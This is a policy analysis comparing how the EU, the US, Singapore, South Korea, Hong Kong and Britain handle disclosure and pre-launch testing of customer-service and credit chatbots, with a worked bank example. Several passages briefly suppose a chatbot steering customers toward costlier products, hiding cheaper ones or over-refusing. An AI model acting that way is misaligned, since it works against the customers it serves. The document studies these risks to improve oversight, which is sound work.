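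One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but a notice buried in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not. The chatbot must also disclose that it is AI if a customer asks. The Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier settings where people are more likely to be misled, such as financial advice and complaints handling. A bank's chatbot could therefore need more than one notice during a long dispute about a payment, but the bank would still not have to test whether the chatbot describes the dispute procedure correctly.

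### Whether a label can calibrate trust

According to the European Commission, disclosure should help people make informed decisions, avoid relying on AI too much and "calibrate their trust". A customer with calibrated trust would rely on a chatbot as much as it deserves, accepting its correct answers and questioning its wrong ones. A notice that the customer is talking to AI is the same for both kinds of answer, so it is unclear how it could help anyone tell them apart.

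Experiments show that disclosure can sharply reduce reliance on chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from either a chatbot or human staff. When the chatbot did not disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew found it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its competence had not changed. Buying less from a sales call may not be bad for customers, so the drop in purchases is little evidence of whether they made better decisions.

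Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 participants medical advice that was identical except for its stated source. Participants rated it less reliable and less empathetic when they believed AI had been involved.

Other studies found no effect or the opposite one. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by about ten percentage points on average. Almost 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly affect how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the message was. In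 *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that people relied more on numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people, in tasks such as guessing a stranger's weight from a photograph. A question about a bank fee may be closer to that kind of task than to medical advice, in which case a label could make customers trust the chatbot more.

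These experiments mostly measured how much people relied on a source, but calibration depends on whether they rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a label makes customers disregard a fifth of its answers at random. On average, they avoid 2 wrong answers but lose 18 right ones. They would do better with a warning on the doubtful answers.

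Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested that kind of warning in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by asking 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and answered more questions correctly. Such warnings help only if the chatbot expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. The AI Act does not require a support chatbot to express doubt.

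A label still has uses that do not depend on calibration. It prevents a firm from passing software off as a person, and it lets customers know when they might want to ask for a member of staff, a right that separate EU rules give them for some financial services. But the evidence gives little support for using a label as a substitute for testing the answers.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

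No high-risk chatbot has had to pass the Article 9 tests yet. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products will now apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for supervision and assessment. Older systems may remain exempt for longer, because the Act generally covers those already in use only once their design changes significantly.

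The standards matter because the Act's wording is general. A provider that follows a harmonised standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply, which the European Commission says leaves the authorities to prove that a product does not. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards covering ten areas, including risk management, accuracy and robustness. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the standards was ready by that update.

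That standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard sets out how to establish and maintain a quality management system. It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires written procedures for testing before, during and after development. An auditor could therefore confirm that a provider tests its credit chatbot on schedule without learning how often the chatbot is wrong.

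The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, deals more directly with the product. The version sent out for comment in May, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has a chapter on testing that covers the test plan, tests in real-world conditions, monitoring and reporting. Providers would have to set objective criteria for how much risk is acceptable, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". That is understandable in a standard meant for every industry, but it means that both the law and the standard let providers decide what level of risk passes the test.

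The tests in the same draft are meant to find risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft includes damage to property only where it can affect one of these three. Even if a provider followed the draft for a fee chatbot, an unexpected €20 charge would probably fall outside its scope.

A third group of drafts, the prEN 18229 series, covers how the system itself behaves. Part 1, on logging, would have providers record what a system does so that someone can reconstruct a decision later. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The way the other parts are divided seems to have changed during drafting. In the German standards body DIN's catalogue entry, *AI trustworthiness framework*, part 2 has a title about accuracy and robustness but a summary about transparency. Accuracy now has its own part 4, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness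 framework* says gives concepts, requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. Part 4 could set out how to measure whether a credit chatbot is right, but it is among the least advanced of the standards, and DIN began its project on it only on 4 August 2026.

The standards are being developed in an awkward order for a law based on thresholds, because a provider can already follow a cited standard for organising its tests but has none for what the tests should measure. Outsiders may also find it hard to follow how the committees reach their decisions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more open.

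### American agencies and South Korean firms

The United States has applied a similar principle to its own government's use of AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to credit, housing and government services. Agencies had to test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and offer people a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply and were to stop using high-impact systems that fell short, although a senior official could waive individual requirements.

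The memorandum is more practical than the EU Act about models bought from vendors. An agency that cannot inspect a vendor's model may test it by querying it and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results. A European bank could do the same with the model behind its chatbot. But the memorandum binds only federal agencies, and its "principal basis" criterion excludes most information services. A government chatbot that explains how to apply for a benefit would not usually need the tests, even if a wrong answer led someone to miss the deadline.

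South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, covers private firms. Its list of high-impact areas resembles Annex III of the EU AI Act and includes loan screening. A firm must check beforehand whether its system is high-impact and can ask the ministry to confirm. If it is, the firm must manage the risks, be able to explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. The Act is weaker than the EU's on testing. It only asks firms to make an effort, both to obtain outside verification or certification before they offer high-impact AI and to assess its effect on people's rights.

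South Korea requires disclosure for both high-impact and generative AI, so a bank's support chatbot there would need a notice much like the European one. A firm that omits the notice can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), but the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing any fines. Of the three regimes, only the EU's will require private firms to test high-risk systems against thresholds set in advance, and its rules take effect last.

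### Two chatbots at one bank

Suppose the bank builds two chatbots on the same bought-in model, one of which explains fees. As the provider of that chatbot, the bank must make sure customers know they are talking to AI. No testing rule applies to it, so the bank breaks none if the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that card payments abroad are free.

The other chatbot asks applicants about their income, rent and debts and estimates whether they can repay a loan. If the bank launches it after 2 December 2027, the bank must first test it against thresholds set in advance, and then sign a declaration of conformity. The bank might compare the chatbot's estimates with those of experienced lending staff, or reword an applicant's answers to see whether the estimate changes. It should also compare error rates between groups of applicants, because the Act's recitals stress the danger of discrimination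 in credit. These duties would apply even if a loan officer approved each result. But the bank would choose the thresholds and check its own work.

Suppose the bank merges the two chatbots, so customers can ask about a fee and apply for a loan in the same conversation. The merged chatbot is high-risk because it handles loans. But where a credit-scoring system has several purposes, the European Commission's draft would limit the compliance check to the high-risk one. On that reading, the bank would have to show how accurately the chatbot estimates whether an applicant can repay, but not whether it tells the same applicant the correct fee for card payments abroad.

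## The case for voluntary standards and testing in proportion to risk

Standards bodies, Singapore's government and much of the AI industry would let each organisation choose its own tests. They expect a bank to test its support chatbot, and to test it more thoroughly if it can cancel cards than if it only gives opening hours. They offer recognised testing methods, but the bank has no legal duty to use them and there is no official pass mark.

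Supporters of voluntary standards mainly argue that chatbot uses vary too much for fixed tests. An airport's chatbot and a bank's may run on the same model, but they answer from different documents and can harm people in different ways. A Singapore-led pilot that paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms gives this argument some support. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), testers rarely used ready-made benchmarks except to look for unsafe content.

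Fixed tests can also displace better ones. A bank that has to write hundreds of questions about subversion and the national image has less time to write questions about refunds. Test methods also change quickly, and a parliament could hardly amend a statute often enough to keep up. When IMDA published version 1.0 of its starter kit in January 2026, it advised readers to check whether better benchmarks had since appeared.

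Supporters of this position still want uniform testing methods. Participants in the pilot asked for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. Each firm would set its own threshold, but buyers could compare firms' results.

### Measuring under the NIST framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, divides AI risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" covers the system's setting and risks, "measure" covers testing, and "manage" covers what the organisation does about the results.

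Under "measure", an organisation chooses a metric for each risk, starting with the most significant, and writes down any risk it will not or cannot measure. It tests the system in conditions similar to those of real use, shows that the system is valid and reliable, and records how far the results apply to other conditions. People who did not build the system should take part. The system should also "fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits". A support chatbot could do that by saying it does not know or by passing the customer to a member of staff.

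NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion document known as the generative AI profile, applies these functions to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks and focuses on four subjects, including pre-deployment testing.

Two of the 12 risks matter most to a bank's customers. NIST uses "confabulation" for what most people call hallucination, and the term includes replies that stray from the question or contradict something the system said earlier. NIST uses "human-AI configuration" for the ways people can misjudge a system, such as treating it as human, relying on it too much, distrusting it without good reason or becoming emotionally entangled with it.

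To address confabulation, NIST suggests that organisations compare models on benchmarks before connecting one to their own documents. It also suggests that they check claims about a model's abilities with empirically validated methods, rather than generalise from narrow or anecdotal tests, and verify the sources the system cites both before and after release. Checking sources would expose a bank's chatbot that links to the price list but gives a fee that isn't on it.

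The suggestions on human-AI interaction are less direct. An organisation should consider telling users that they are dealing with AI, test its instructions on real users, and keep a record of human-like features in the interface, such as pictures of people or mentions of feelings. It should also give the test results to whoever approves the release. These are sensible precautions, but a count of human-like features does not show whether customers rely on the chatbot too much. The bank would learn more by showing customers a mix of right and wrong replies and recording which they acted on.

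NIST warns that current tests may be inadequate, unsystematic or poorly matched to the setting where people will use the system. A model that passes a professional licensing exam may still be unreliable in that profession, and attempts to break a system's safeguards do not systematically measure whether its ordinary answers are right. Benchmark results may not carry over to real use, partly because small changes in a prompt's wording can change the reply. In the profile, NIST therefore recommends field tests and structured public feedback. It later included field tests in an evaluation programme called ARIA.

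These admissions support both sides. If the methods are this immature, it may be too early to write them into law, but a company could also follow every suggestion and still not know how its chatbot will behave with customers.

Both documents were still in use in 2026, though their political support had changed. NIST wrote the profile under President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That July, the Trump administration used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the framework. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. By mid-2026, it was revising version 1.0 of the framework but still offered it for download alongside the 2024 profile.

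### What an ISO certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Outside auditors can certify that a company meets it. They look for an AI policy, clear responsibilities, assessments of risk and of effects on people, and a procedure for correcting problems. One group of the standard's controls covers an AI system's life cycle, including how the company checks that the system works. IMDA describes its testing guidance as aligned with that group.

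The company sets the criteria for those checks and may leave out a control if it explains why in a document called the statement of applicability. A certificate is therefore good evidence that a bank has a procedure for testing chatbots, but not that its chatbot answers correctly. It may not cover the chatbot, because the company also decides which activities the auditor examines. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks in between, and a chatbot may change models several times in that time. A bank buying a chatbot from a certified vendor should ask for the scope of the certificate, the statement of applicability and, above all, the latest test results.

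ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society. An organisation using it describes the system's intended uses and foreseeable misuses, works out who could benefit or be harmed, and revisits the assessment when the system changes. For the bank, this could reveal a problem that a list of technical risks would miss, such as a customer in debt who stops paying a bill because the chatbot promised a refund. The assessment would not measure how often the chatbot makes such promises. A company can't be certified to the standard because it contains guidance rather than requirements.

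The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. Its overview, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, came out in 2025 and adapts an established series of software testing standards to AI. Under it, testers identify the risks specific to an AI system and use them to select test techniques for its data, its model and the complete system. Organisations set their own pass marks. Other parts of the series, including one on red teaming, were still in development when the overview appeared. Another of these, on the quality of generative systems that take and return text, would cover most support chatbots.

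Few standards deal specifically with customer conversations. ISO 18295, from 2017, sets service requirements for customer contact centres and the companies that use them, but it predates chatbots built on large language models. The IEEE, an engineers' association, has a more closely related project, P3128, on evaluating the capabilities of AI dialogue systems. Neither sets a maximum error rate for, say, a bank chatbot's answers about fees.

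Tuan and Sanyal complain more broadly that AI governance documents specify what to verify but not how. They tried to fill this gap by automatically generating test scenarios from a structured description of an industry's rules. In their pilot, these scenarios covered 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, against 33.1% for scenarios built around imaginary users. The advantage over asking a language model to write scenarios was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even their method left more than half the requirements untested, so a company that follows a recognised method may still leave large gaps in its testing.

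### How Singapore's starter kit works

Singapore's starter kit gives much more practical instruction. An organisation first identifies the risks that matter for its application and sets a threshold for each. It then runs the tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

IMDA suggests basing the amount of testing on how severe and how likely a failure would be. A bank's support chatbot would rank fairly high. The public can type anything into it, it may be connected to their accounts, and it produces too many replies for staff to check. Its users include elderly and distressed people. The developer's own tests of the underlying model may make some failures less likely, though.

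The kit pairs each of its five risks with tests of the finished application's output and tests of the parts inside it.

| Risk | Tests of the output | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Are answers right within the chatbot's subject, and does it decline questions outside it? | Document search |
| Bias in decisions | Do results differ between groups, or when only a personal attribute changes? | Model, system prompt, input filter |
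| Undesirable content | What kinds appear, how easily can users elicit them, and does the chatbot refuse too much? | Filters, system prompt |
| Data leakage | What kinds of data leak, how easily, and does the chatbot refuse too much? | Filters, system prompt |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Does it resist attacks typed by a user, or hidden in material that it reads? | Filters, system prompt |

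For red teaming, the kit adds measures such as the share of acceptable replies, the share of refusals and the number of turns before the chatbot gives an unsafe reply. IMDA also advises testers to repeat the tests and look at the best, worst and average scores.

Accuracy is harder to score than it looks. One common measure counts how many words a reply shares with an approved answer. If the approved answer is "Card payments abroad are not free" and the chatbot replies "Card payments abroad are free", the reply is wrong but scores 91% on the usual formula, F1. F1 combines the share of the reply's words found in the approved answer with the share of the approved answer's words found in the reply. IMDA points out that such measures also penalise correct paraphrases. Measures that compare meaning can avoid both faults, but they usually need another model to mark the replies.

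For longer replies, the kit recommends splitting the text into separate claims and calculating two figures:

- precision = accurate claims in the reply ÷ all claims in the reply
- completeness = accurate claims in the reply ÷ all claims in the approved answer

Suppose the approved answer about paying abroad contains five claims, and the chatbot makes four, three of them correct. Its precision is 75% and its completeness is 60%. IMDA says that a question-answering service may put precision first, because users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. But a customer who has never heard of the bank's fee-free account won't know to ask about it. If the bank includes that account in the approved answer, the completeness score can reveal that a chatbot leaves out cheaper products.

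When there is no approved answer, testers can check whether the reply is grounded, meaning that the source documents support every claim in it. AI Verify Foundation warns that some tools check only that the documents don't contradict the reply. Such a tool would pass a chatbot that promises a refund within five days when the documents give no deadline. A grounded reply can also be wrong if the documents are out of date, such as last year's price list.

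IMDA, like the EU's AI Act, calls for organisations to set thresholds before testing. For illegal content and subjects such as self-harm, the kit allows no failures on the benchmark. Where no absolute standard is obvious, the organisation can compare the chatbot with human staff, similar products, the underlying model or its own previous version. For a bank, the comparison with staff is the most natural, but it can be too lenient because a faulty chatbot can affect far more customers than one badly trained employee.

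According to the kit, Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, offers 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing replies, and by default expects 95% of the replies to be safe. An agency that ran all 1,600 could therefore pass with 80 unsafe replies. A stricter rule applies to the most serious failures, and even one reply that could harmfully mislead citizens calls for investigation. This rule avoids the main weakness of the single average in China's test.

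After the tests, an organisation may lower a threshold if it has a proper justification, such as a new safeguard elsewhere in the service. That is reasonable, because a chatbot that scores 94% is less risky if staff check its doubtful replies. But the organisation that wants to launch also decides whether its justification is good enough.

Free software called Moonshot runs many of the tests. AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* gives an example in which the user selects a test for data disclosure, chooses how many prompts to run and receives a grade from A to E. An A from 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A from 2,000. IMDA says generic benchmarks will not cover the particular sensitive data an application can reach, so the bank would still have to write tests around its own customer records.

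The kit is also weaker on chatbots that carry out tasks, because it concentrates on applications that generate text and mostly leaves other systems to future work. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* includes a separate governance framework for chatbots that carry out tasks, updated with case studies in May 2026. A bank whose chatbot can cancel a card would need both documents, as well as tests of what the chatbot does to the account.

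### What the pilot found difficult

The pilot began in February 2025 and required the outside firms to test the complete applications. Five of the 17 applications served customers or citizens. The chatbots included Changi Airport's AskMax concierge, the assistant in Singapore's HealthHub service, a public road safety chatbot, and Fourtitude's customer service product for utilities and public bodies in Malaysia.

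The chatbots' owners worried about different risks. Fourtitude wanted to know whether its chatbot might offend religious, cultural or racial sensitivities in Malaysia, so the testers wrote attacks around those subjects. HealthHub's owner was concerned about content that could harm someone's wellbeing, such as bad advice about alcohol. Two firms tested Changi Airport's chatbot. Prism Eval tried thousands of adversarial messages in six categories, including hate, illegal activity and manipulation. Guardrails AI simulated travellers to look for hallucinations, toxic replies and refusals of questions the chatbot should have answered.

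The "manipulation" category is easy to misread. According to IMDA, the tester was checking whether hostile messages could draw unwanted replies out of the chatbot, so a chatbot could resist all of them and still nudge ordinary travellers towards the most expensive lounge.

Inaccuracy was the most common concern in the pilot, named for 15 of the 17 applications. Unsafe content and breaches of use-specific rules were each named for nine. Only one deployer listed inadequate transparency to users, and the published list has no entry for acting against the user's interests. This is predictable when deployers choose which risks to test, since a company is unlikely to pay an outside firm to find out whether its chatbot puts the company's interests ahead of the user's.

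Finding or creating suitable test data was the most common difficulty, affecting 13 of the 17 pairs. Historical records were scarce, and confidentiality sometimes kept testers from accessing data, system prompts or even the application. Five pairs had trouble with the technical connection to the application or its speed. Four could not see enough of what happened inside it, which made failures hard to trace, and four struggled to get time with subject experts. In three cases, the same question produced different replies, so the results were hard to repeat.

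Scoring was also difficult. In a hospital application that summarised medical reports, a standard measure could give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong polyp count might make the whole summary useless. A bank would face the same problem if a reply described the dispute procedure correctly but got the deadline wrong. Testers used language models as judges for 14 applications and human reviewers for 13, with the reviewers often checking the automated scores.

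Choosing the tests took so long that there was little time to run them. Most testers used a few hundred cases, although two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. That is about as long as the hand marking in China's compulsory test, or longer, so tailored testing does not clearly take less work. However, more of the effort goes into questions that matter to the particular service.

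The pilot can't show how well the chatbots performed, because AI Verify Foundation and IMDA deliberately did not ask for the test results. That choice probably made companies more willing to take part. The pilot also provides limited evidence about testing before release. Nine applications were in full production, seven were in beta or open to selected users, and only one was still in testing. Some companies may have done their own checks before launch, but the outside testers mostly started after people had begun using the product.

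### Who tests when nobody has to

One objection to voluntary testing is that the firms that most need it are the least likely to do it. A careful bank would test its chatbot anyway, but a careless one can launch earlier and save money by skipping the tests. Customers can't tell from the chat window whether the chatbot was tested.

There is little data on how serious this problem is. The companies that joined the pilot or commented on the starter kit were volunteers, so their number can't be used to estimate what share of chatbot operators test. Companies that use the kit don't have to report doing so or publish their scores, so reliable figures on uptake are hard to collect.

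The pilot suggests that testing will be hardest for organisations without deep expertise or large security budgets. One participant, Nicolas Miailhe of Prism Eval, complained about the cost and complexity for them. Free tools such as Moonshot help, but someone still has to write the questions and approve the answers. Outside testing might compensate for a lack of expertise. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, about a test of Singapore Airlines' search assistant, argues that outsiders find blind spots and build trust. This is plausible, although Resaro sells such tests.

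Defenders reply that voluntary standards often stop being voluntary. The EU gives legal weight to harmonised standards, and China's regulators use a formally "recommended" standard to decide which services may launch. Texas offers a legal defence to companies that follow NIST's framework. KPMG (2026) expects that a voluntary draft NIST profile on AI and cybersecurity could become a benchmark that regulators and others use to judge a company's diligence.

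Contracts can have the same effect without any new law. Five of the pilot's deployers, including Fourtitude, were making products for other businesses. A utility that buys Fourtitude's chatbot can demand test results before it signs and write a threshold into the contract. It is also better placed than its own customers to understand the results. In the sandbox programme that followed the pilot, AI Verify Foundation looks for testing firms that can distinguish a test of the underlying model from a test of the application. Buyers would benefit from including that distinction in their contracts too.

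I find this reply persuasive for vendors that sell to large, cautious clients.

The case for voluntary standards is weaker for a bank that builds its own chatbot, because no outside buyer insists on tests. The bank's customers have a contract with it, but they don't negotiate the terms and are unlikely to ask for a precision score. A law that adopts a standard also adopts the standard's gaps. If a regulator accepted an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of diligence, a bank with orderly procedures and an inaccurate chatbot could satisfy the regulator.

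### The bank writes its own test

A conscientious bank could use the starter kit to build a far more relevant test for its support chatbot than China's standard or the EU's AI Act would require. It might write 200 questions about fees, disputed payments and refunds, have experienced staff approve the answers, and decide in advance that 97% of the chatbot's replies must be correct and none may disclose another customer's details. It could ask each question three times, with different wording, and add some that the chatbot should pass to a person.

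Say the chatbot gets 188 of the 200 right, or 94%. The bank could delay the launch and correct the faults. It could instead add a link to the price list under every reply, record this as a safeguard and lower the threshold to 93%. The kit permits a lower threshold if the justification is sound, and no outsider has to review the bank's reasoning or see the 12 wrong answers.

The test may miss the chatbot's false claim that card payments abroad are free, depending on where the approved answers come from. The kit suggests that organisations can generate questions and answers from the chatbot's own document collection, by hand or automatically. If that collection still holds the price list from before the spring, the approved answer will also be that payments abroad are free, and the chatbot will be marked correct for repeating it. To find the mistake, someone at the bank would have to check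 the approved answers against its current fees.

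## The case for leaving testing to financial and health regulators

Supporters of a sector-by-sector approach would have financial and health regulators apply their existing rules to chatbots, and they see no need for a general AI law. Under a voluntary standard, no outsider has to review a bank's reasons for lowering its own pass mark, but bank supervisors can already demand to see such decisions. Makers of many medical devices must satisfy a regulator before they can sell them.

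Harker (2026), who used to run the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that bank examiners already have some tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), an American trade body, likewise told the US government that long-standing guidance on banks' models was still an effective foundation as banks adopted AI.

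The best argument for this approach is that a tester has to know the industry. Uduimoh, Yusuf and Osho (2026), in *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems*, asked six commercial language models to sort 150 messages into safe, suspicious and scam. The 66 safe messages followed the formats that Nigerian banks and payment firms use. A specialist in Nigerian financial security checked every label, because genuine messages can look odd to an outsider. Several models labelled most of the genuine messages suspicious or fraudulent. A chatbot built on one of those models might tell a customer that a real bank alert was a scam, and general safety benchmarks would not reveal the problem.

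The same paper shows that a regulator with the right knowledge may not use it. In March 2026 Nigeria's central bank ordered banks and payment firms to install automated systems, including AI, against money laundering. It required yearly audits afterwards but did not specify any test before purchase.

### How a bank validates a model

The American version of this argument rests on model risk management, the checks banks run on the statistical models they use to price loans or estimate losses. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out these checks in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7.

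Under that guidance, people who hadn't built the model and had no stake in its approval would normally validate it before the bank relied on it. They first checked whether the theory, assumptions and data behind its design suited its purpose. Then they compared its outputs with what happened, which bankers call outcomes analysis. Suppose a model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 420 do. If defaults are independent, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 35, so the model is probably wrong. After approval, the bank kept monitoring the model in case the bank's customers or products changed. The guidance also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing in the bank to get the model changed.

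Most of this would suit a support chatbot. A validator could ask why the search system should be expected to find the current price list, and could rerun the tests whenever a fee changes. Outcomes analysis is harder because, while a lender eventually learns whether a loan defaults, no later event shows whether the chatbot quoted the right fee unless the customer notices the charge and complains. The validator would therefore have to look up the correct answers.

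### What replaced the 2011 guidance

American regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced new guidance from the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, and a covering letter from the Federal Reserve confirms that it replaces SR 11-7. The new guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it does not cover a support chatbot built on a language model.

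The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main steps for the models it still covers. A bank should generally validate a model before first using it, although a bank with an urgent business need may start earlier if it adds safeguards. Banks should also validate models they buy, even when the vendor withholds the code. But the agencies expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. Examiners can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

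Removing the exclusion would not be enough to bring chatbots under the guidance. The guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates", a phrase that describes a credit score much better than a sentence about card fees. SR 11-7 used the same phrase, so it never clearly covered chatbots either. The guidance is also mainly about protecting the bank. The harms it lists are financial losses, errors in the accounts and bad business decisions. If a chatbot tells customers that a service is free and the bank then charges them, the bank may make money from the error until customers complain.

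Banks still have to control the risks of generative AI. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that general risk management expectations still apply to the excluded tools. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers must now resolve many of the difficulties themselves. Even the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, Michelle Bowman, has asked whether the existing guidance is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In April the agencies said they would soon seek public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

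### What American examiners now ask

Bank examiners began asking about AI without waiting for new rules. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that the questions were coming up in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes a set of questions, document requests and risk tiers from the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks.

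On 4 November the OCC (2026) issued a framework for its examiners that deals mainly with generative and agentic AI and names customer service among the uses it covers. Following a presidential order that autumn, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. The OCC wants a bank's controls to depend on what could go wrong and how much authority the system has, rather than on how advanced it is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated one that only drafts internal documents.

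Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises what a bank might do before launching a chatbot. The bank could write down what the chatbot is and is not for, which data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person must step in. It could also assess how serious and reversible a failure would be for customers. The appropriate amount of testing and the testers' degree of independence depend on how important the use is. After launch, the bank could monitor rare but harmful failures as well as average performance.

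Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations for banks, and that the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess themselves. An examiner can ask how a bank tested its chatbot, but the framework sets no minimum standard for that testing. Examiners may also find it harder to object. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat wants regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising a bank, because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

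Outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works because American bank examinations are confidential. Customers wouldn't know whether an examiner had forced a dozen banks to fix their chatbots, or none.

### Singapore, Hong Kong and Britain

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), has gone further than the American agencies by stating what it expects of firms. It issued guidelines on AI risk management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and every kind of AI, in proportion to the risk, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank is responsible for AI that other companies develop or run for it.

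MAS proposed the guidelines in November 2025. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) lists their four subjects as oversight, risk management systems, controls over an AI system's life cycle, and the staff and skills a firm needs. The proposed life cycle controls include evaluation and testing before launch. A bank would rate each system by its possible impact, its complexity and how much the bank relies on it, then apply stricter controls to systems with higher ratings.

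The oversight rules start on 7 October 2027 and the life cycle controls on 7 October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. MAS guidelines do not have the force of law, but MAS can consider a firm's neglect of them when it assesses the firm. Banks that want to start sooner can use two publications from March 2026 that Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes: a toolkit from MAS, and a handbook on guardrails for generative AI from Singapore's banking association. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that MAS plans to consult on agentic AI in 2027, which may lead to more guidance for chatbots that carry out tasks.

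In an August 2024 circular on customer-facing generative AI, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority said it expects banks to keep a person in control during the early stages of use, so that the output is accurate and not misleading. Banks should also tell customers that the service uses generative AI and, as far as practicable, let them opt out and deal with a person instead. If a person has to check every reply, the chatbot loses most of its speed, so the sensible first step for a cautious bank is probably a tool that drafts answers for its staff.

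The authority also runs a sandbox, a controlled setting where banks try out generative AI with computing power and advice from supervisors. The first group, in December 2024, had 15 projects from 10 banks, and the second, in October 2025, had 27 projects from 20 banks. The sandbox lets supervisors see problems before customers do, but banks can launch a chatbot without taking part.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has said it does not plan special rules for AI. It relies largely on the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, which requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. These obligations come closer to requiring loyalty to the customer than anything in China's test or in the American guidance on models. The FCA could treat hidden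 commercial steering by the bank's chatbot as a breach.

The Duty also requires firms, where appropriate, to test communications before sending them to customers and to check afterwards whether people understand them. This works well for an identical letter sent to 100,000 people. With a chatbot, the bank can only test a sample of possible replies, and the rule sets no sample size or acceptable error rate.

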